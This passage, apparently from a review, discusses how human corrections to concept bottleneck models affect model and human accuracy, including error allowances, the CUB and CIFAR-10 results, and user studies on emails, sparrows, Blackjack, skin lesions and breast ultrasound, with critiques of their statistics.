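In the original sparrow example, the model gave the shadowed white throat a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a person who is right 80% of the time reports a white throat, the probability rises to 31%. It would rise to 50% if the person were right 90% of the time, and to 92% if they were right 99% of the time. At 31%, the score is still −1.0, so the model keeps the wrong species even though the person was right. The drawback of weighing answers by the person's reliability is that it weakens true corrections when the model is confidently wrong.

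The latent-class CBM can also compare a person's answers with one another. Park simulated mistakes in November 2026 by flipping each answer with a probability ε of 10% or 20%. To allow for them, the model replaces the probability p that a concept is present in a latent class with the probability that the person will say so:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

In the earlier example, two classes were equally likely, and the black crown and black throat each had a probability of 0.9 in class A and 0.1 in class B. With ε at 20%, the probability that the person reports a black crown is 0.74 in class A and 0.26 in class B. The report raises the chance of a black throat from 50% to 69%, compared with 82% if the model treats the report as certain. A mistaken "absent" lowers the chance to 31%, compared with 18% if treated as certain. As more answers arrive, one that doesn't fit the rest has little effect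 on the class probabilities.

The other two models allow for error more simply, by receiving 0.8 instead of 1 for "present" and 0.2 instead of 0 for "absent". The table gives the normalised area under the intervention curve when 20% of the answers are wrong and questions about the most uncertain concepts come first.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before corrections | Area, no mistakes | Area, 20% wrong, full trust | Area, 20% wrong, with allowance |
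|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Hard CBM | 67.3% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| CUB | Stochastic CBM | 69.9% | 98.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| CUB | Latent-class CBM | 72.4% | 99.3% | 82.3% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard CBM | 68.8% | 81.9% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stochastic CBM | 70.9% | 83.0% | 67.1% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent-class CBM | 71.5% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 78.5% |

With full trust, the models with the largest areas when all answers were correct also lost the most when some were wrong. On CUB, the area fell by 13 points for the hard CBM, 15 for the stochastic CBM and 17 for the latent-class CBM, which went from first place to last. Propagation contributes to these losses because a false answer also changes the predictions for other concepts. With 10% of the answers wrong, the latent-class CBM was still ahead with full trust, at 95.9%.

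The CIFAR-10 results fit the break-even rule. The models predict about 86% of the dataset's concept values correctly. Corrections from people who are right 90% of the time improved all three models, with areas of 75% to 77%. When people were right 80% of the time, less often than the models, fully trusting them made every model perform worse on average than ignoring them.

CUB follows the rule less closely. The models get 95% or 96% of its concept values right, yet fully trusting people who are right only 80% of the time raised average label accuracy by about 10 to 16 points. This is probably because the 112 concepts contain far more information than f needs to identify a species. Random mistakes are scattered among many correct values that still describe the right bird, whereas g's mistakes tend to occur together and may describe a different species. Real people's mistakes can also occur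 together. Someone who mistakes a shadow for black plumage may get the crown, forehead and nape all wrong, which would make the mistake harder to detect from the other answers.

The allowance lowered the hard CBM's area on CUB at both error rates, from 92.9% to 83.4% when 10% of the answers were wrong. Entering 0.9 or 0.1 still discards the model's own prediction. If the model is 99% sure that a bird has a black crown and the person agrees, the value falls from 0.99 to 0.9, so the person's agreement makes the input to f less certain. An allowance for error works better when the model combines the answer with its own evidence.

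Park also gave each model the exact error rate, which was the same for every concept and every photograph. A real system would have to estimate it, and a single average could be badly wrong for some concepts. The language model that corrected the robots was right about 80% of the time overall but only half the time on knees. With ε set to 20%, a model would treat the corrector's answers about knees as four times as likely to be right as wrong, even though they contain no information. Estimating a separate error rate for each concept would avoid this, but would require each corrector's answers on examples whose true values are known.

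## What happens when people do the correcting

When a person corrects a concept, three things can improve. The model's output can become more accurate, which is all an oracle test measures. The person's final decision can become more accurate, which is what matters when a doctor signs the diagnosis. The person can also get better at judging when to follow or overrule the model.

Correcting a model's predicted concepts can improve its output without affecting the user's decision, or help the user decide whether to rely on the model without improving its output. If a radiologist has already recognised severe arthritis, correcting the model's prediction about a bone spur may fix its grade without changing their diagnosis. If the radiologist changes a few values and the grade changes implausibly, they may rightly decide to ignore the model.

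### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test, with 363 participants classifying emails and 342 classifying birds. Each participant judged ten items in one of four randomly assigned groups:

- *No help.* Participants saw only the email or photograph.
- *Label only.* They also saw the model's predicted label.
- *Fixed concepts.* They saw the label and which of six concepts the model had detected.
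- *Editable concepts.* They saw the same display, but could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the label changed.

The email task was to tell legitimate messages from fraudulent ones, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The bird task was to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, using concepts such as "white throat" and "striped chest". The model was right on eight of the ten items. Participants received no feedback, and the five most accurate in each group won £5.

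Bogani and colleagues chose contrasting tasks. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is a matter of opinion. The sparrows are unfamiliar to most people, though anyone can check a bird for stripes. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts.

| Group | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
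|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, all three groups with help did better than the group without it. In the bird study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help. The three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy in either study. Someone who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%, only two or three points below the groups that saw concepts.

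Corrections also had much more room to improve the model on the sparrows than on the emails. On the full set of test emails, the model was right 92.3% of the time with its own concept values and 93% with the recorded ones, so even perfect corrections would hardly have helped. On the sparrows, the figures were 81.4% and 100%. Bogani and colleagues attribute the stronger bird results to the unfamiliar task and the clear-cut concepts, but the greater room for improvement is another possible explanation.

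The 100% on birds reflects CUB's class-level labels. Participants who could edit concepts scored well below that. The study measured their final answers, not the model's label after each edit, so it is unclear whether they failed to correct the concepts or corrected them and then ignored the new label.

### Do editable concepts beat a plain label?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs, and particularly the ability to edit concepts, can improve decisions more than a plain label does. On birds, the editable group scored 83% and the label-only group 79%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .637). After the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 participants who had never changed a concept, the rest averaged 86%, which was just significantly better than label only (p = .049). This is the only comparison that supports the claim about editing. The same exclusion on emails didn't produce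 a significant difference (p = .257).

Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and the exclusion undid this. It probably removed less engaged participants from the editable group, while similar people stayed in the label-only group because they could not be identified. Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails.

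Their supplementary figures weaken this reply. Before the exclusion, the odds of a right answer about a bird were 1.98 times as high with editable concepts as with no help. The exclusion raised that ratio by about a third, to 2.69. On emails, it raised the ratio by about a quarter, from 1.65 to 2.04, even though participants were no more accurate on the emails where they edited a concept. Self-selection could therefore account for much of the rise on birds too.

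The most direct test of editing compares people who could edit the concepts with people who saw fixed ones, because both groups saw the same information. The two groups scored almost the same in both studies. Even after the exclusion, the difference on birds (86% against 82%) was not significant (p = .710). Most of any benefit may have come from seeing the concepts rather than editing them.

Bogani and colleagues also compared individual trials. Participants with editable concepts classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The bird result also holds among participants who edited at least once, and the analysis accounts for differences in participants' accuracy and in the difficulty of the photographs.

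The participants decided when to edit. Someone may change "striped chest" only when they can see the stripes clearly, and they would probably have named the right species on those photographs anyway. Enabling editing on a random half of each participant's photographs would give a fairer comparison.

### When the model is wrong

Overall accuracy can rise even if people follow the model's mistakes, as long as the model is usually right. The next table splits the bird results by whether the model's label was correct. The values marked "about" are calculated from the overall accuracies, so rounding could shift them by several points.

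| Group | Model right (8 birds) | Model wrong (2 birds) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable concepts | 89% | 60% |
| Editable concepts, excluding those who never edited | 91% | 65% |

All three kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right and apparently less accurate when it was wrong. The drop in accuracy looks smallest with editable concepts, which would make sense if editing exposes mistakes. However, none of the differences on birds the model mislabelled was significant, and each participant saw only two such birds.

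Most of the accuracy gained by excluding people who never edited came from birds the model had labelled correctly, not from the remaining participants resisting more of the model's errors, as Bogani and colleagues say. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled birds rose by five points, but these were only a fifth of the birds, so they added one point to the total. The two-point rise on the other birds added 1.6. Compared with label only, the remaining participants were significantly better only on birds the model had labelled correctly. If editing helped, it seems to have helped people accept right labels more than catch wrong ones.

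The clearest sign of better reliance came on the emails, from fixed concepts, which participants could not edit. When the model was wrong, participants with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = .047). Editable concepts did not significantly improve accuracy over the label alone on these emails.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), which studies a medical system without concepts, shows that clinicians' overall accuracy can improve even when they are not very good at telling a model's good advice from its bad advice. Clinicians made 800 assessments of throat disease before and after seeing the model's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about seven points because the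 model was right in two thirds of the assessments. But clinicians who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer in 39% of cases when it was right and 30% when it was wrong.

### What people changed, and how far they trusted the model

Participants in both of Bogani and colleagues' studies could find some of the model's concept errors. On emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

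Two thirds of the wrong bird concepts stayed wrong, partly because about a third of the participants in each study never changed anything. Even those who did edit changed only about half of the wrong bird concepts.

Participants had many concepts to correct because the bird model had learned its concepts from other species. On the two sparrows, it detected an average of 67% of the concepts that were present. Participants also saw some concepts under new names, such as "crested head" for CUB's "brown crown" and "warm-coloured eyebrow" for its "buff nape". The label predictor f was trained on the recorded values for brown crowns, so a participant who looked for a crest was judging a different feature.

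Trust in the model, averaged over eight questions, did not differ significantly between the groups. When asked whether the system could do the task better than a novice, people who had edited concepts gave a median rating of 3.5 out of 7 on emails and 4 on birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the label-only groups. This difference, too, was significant only after excluding people who never edited. A slightly lower rating may not be a drawback, since the model was wrong on one item in five.

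People who could edit the concepts were more confident in their bird classifications than people who had no help, with medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. On emails, confidence did not differ between the groups.

An exploratory analysis of the bird study suggests that being able to fix a harmless concept error may also make people less likely to reject a correct label because of it. When the model's label was right, each additional concept error in the fixed display cut the odds that participants would choose that label by about 28%. There was no such drop with editable concepts. The two groups differed significantly (p = .042), although neither trend was significant alone.

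### Blackjack and skin disease

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested CBMs with 104 lay users and 12 skin specialists. The lay users, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. A model predicted concepts from the cards, such as the player's total, and suggested a move. Half of the players had a model that was right on 98.9% of test examples, and the other half had one that was right on 81.3%.

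Each model had four groups of 13 players. One group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concepts, and a third could change the concepts with sliders. The last group had the sliders and heat maps of the image areas that had influenced the model. Furby and colleagues scored each move against a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect the scores.

Seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one (p = .042 for the two combined). Being able to edit them did not raise accuracy significantly further. Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them, and those 23 were not significantly more accurate than the rest (p = .195).

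In the groups without heat maps, players who edited the weaker model's concepts chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the better model, players who edited chose it less often, 83.8% of the time compared with 86.6%. This makes sense, since there is more to correct in a weaker model, but each figure comes from a few self-selected players.

Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 edits as exploratory. They counted an edit as a likely correction only if the player moved a slider once, to a value close to 0 or 1. Players returned the slider to roughly its original position 60 times. Measuring the model's accuracy after every edit therefore mixes corrections with exploratory edits. The edits usually made the concept values more accurate, but only the weaker model's suggestions improved.

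Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had edited concepts and 77.1% of the others. Because this agreement improved accuracy only with the weaker model, Furby and colleagues warn that editing can lead to over-trust. That is a strange conclusion about a model that is right 99% of the time, since following it would rarely lead players to a wrong move. Some players may have preferred a different strategy from the one in the guide.

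In the second study, dermatology doctors, consultants and trainees each judged ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts from SkinCon and was right on seven of the ten. Seven of the 12 specialists made a total of 93 edits, and 14 of these changed the model's label. Those who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

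The specialists' edits improved the model's concept values but mostly did not improve its own accuracy. A lack of skill may not be the reason, because even an oracle's corrections removed less than half of the error on SkinCon in Shin and colleagues' tests.

Furby and colleagues conclude that editing concepts helps people adjust their trust in the model to the right level. The specialists' diagnosis matched the model's original label on 65.6% of the images where they edited concepts and 81.8% of the others, and the first figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But someone can agree with a model 70% of the time and still agree with it on images it labels wrongly. The specialists may also have edited concepts because they already disagreed with the label.

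Neither study had the control groups needed to isolate the effect of editing, as Bogani and colleagues point out. All the skin specialists had editable concepts, so nobody knows how they would have done alone, with just the label, or with fixed concepts. The Blackjack study had no group that played without help. Its only unaided result, 74.4%, comes from each player's first game, when they had the least practice. The sliders may also have confused players, because many of the concepts could only be true or false.

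Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier success with a text recommender modelled on CBMs. Participants edited the concepts the system used to select documents for them, and its recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. People know their own interests better than a model does, so this task met the first condition for useful corrections far more easily than identifying a skin disease did.

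### How many concepts a person can handle

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts, drawing on *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). That study tested how well 125 crowdworkers could recognise concepts in photographs of places such as bedrooms. Each participant saw ten photographs. Three groups had to mark which concepts were present in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group.

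| Concepts to check | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

Participants with longer lists spent less time on each concept and missed more. At the last group's pace, going through CUB's 112 concepts would take nearly three minutes per bird.

The experiment also shows how human errors affect a linear label predictor. The interface scored each of four possible places by adding up the weights of the concepts a participant had marked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs where the true concepts gave the model's predicted place the highest score, so perfect answers would have matched the model every time. The participants' answers matched it only 63% to 65% of the time, regardless of the length of the list.

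This is harder than correcting a CBM, where a person starts from the model's predictions and can leave most of them unchanged. But it is close to what happens at the right end of an intervention curve.

When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64, though they knew that longer explanations matched the model's predictions more often. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. That limit reflects these preferences, since the researchers didn't test recognition with more than 32 concepts, and accuracy was already falling on much shorter lists.

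Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues used a selection policy to shorten the list, so their participants had to find the errors themselves.

### Clinicians

Research on medical CBMs often refers to clinicians without involving any. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), for example, describes an idealised workflow in which a clinician corrects a cancer-imaging model's concepts before the diagnosis. In the experiment, however, recorded labels replaced every wrong prediction, and the paper leaves tests with radiologists to future work. The model's ranking score rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for breast masses.

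*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems. Only two used concept bottlenecks. In one, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans as useful. The review lists neither study among those that measured an effect on clinicians' decisions.

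The wider evidence in the review gives reason not to assume that clinicians who approve of a system rely on it appropriately. Of 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of these and did harm in two, while the other two had mixed or null results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the system on 86% of the examples where its predictions had been made wrong on purpose. Ud Din and colleagues rate most of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because the studies involved so few clinicians.

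A more recent study comes closer to testing concepts that experts supply. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists assess 300 cases. The radiologists first worked alone, describing each lesion in standard terms such as its shape and margin. More than two weeks later, they reassessed the cases with the help of a model, which had estimated the risk of cancer from the image and each radiologist's own description.

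With this help, the radiologists detected 74.0% of the cancers, up from 67.9%, and the share of harmless lesions they classified correctly stayed at about 83%. They changed the risk grade in 237 of 2,400 assessments. Of these changes, 175 were in the right direction, mostly raising the grade of a cancer, and 62 in the wrong direction. The model alone detected 84.6% of the cancers, so the radiologists still missed many that it had found.

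These results for the final decision are encouraging, but the radiologists were describing lesions, not correcting a model's predictions. The model also received the image directly, so a description could not override the visual evidence as it would in a CBM. The assisted reading always came second, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the cases again. Zhong and colleagues also had no group that received a prediction based on the image alone, so the study can't show whether the radiologists' descriptions improved the advice.
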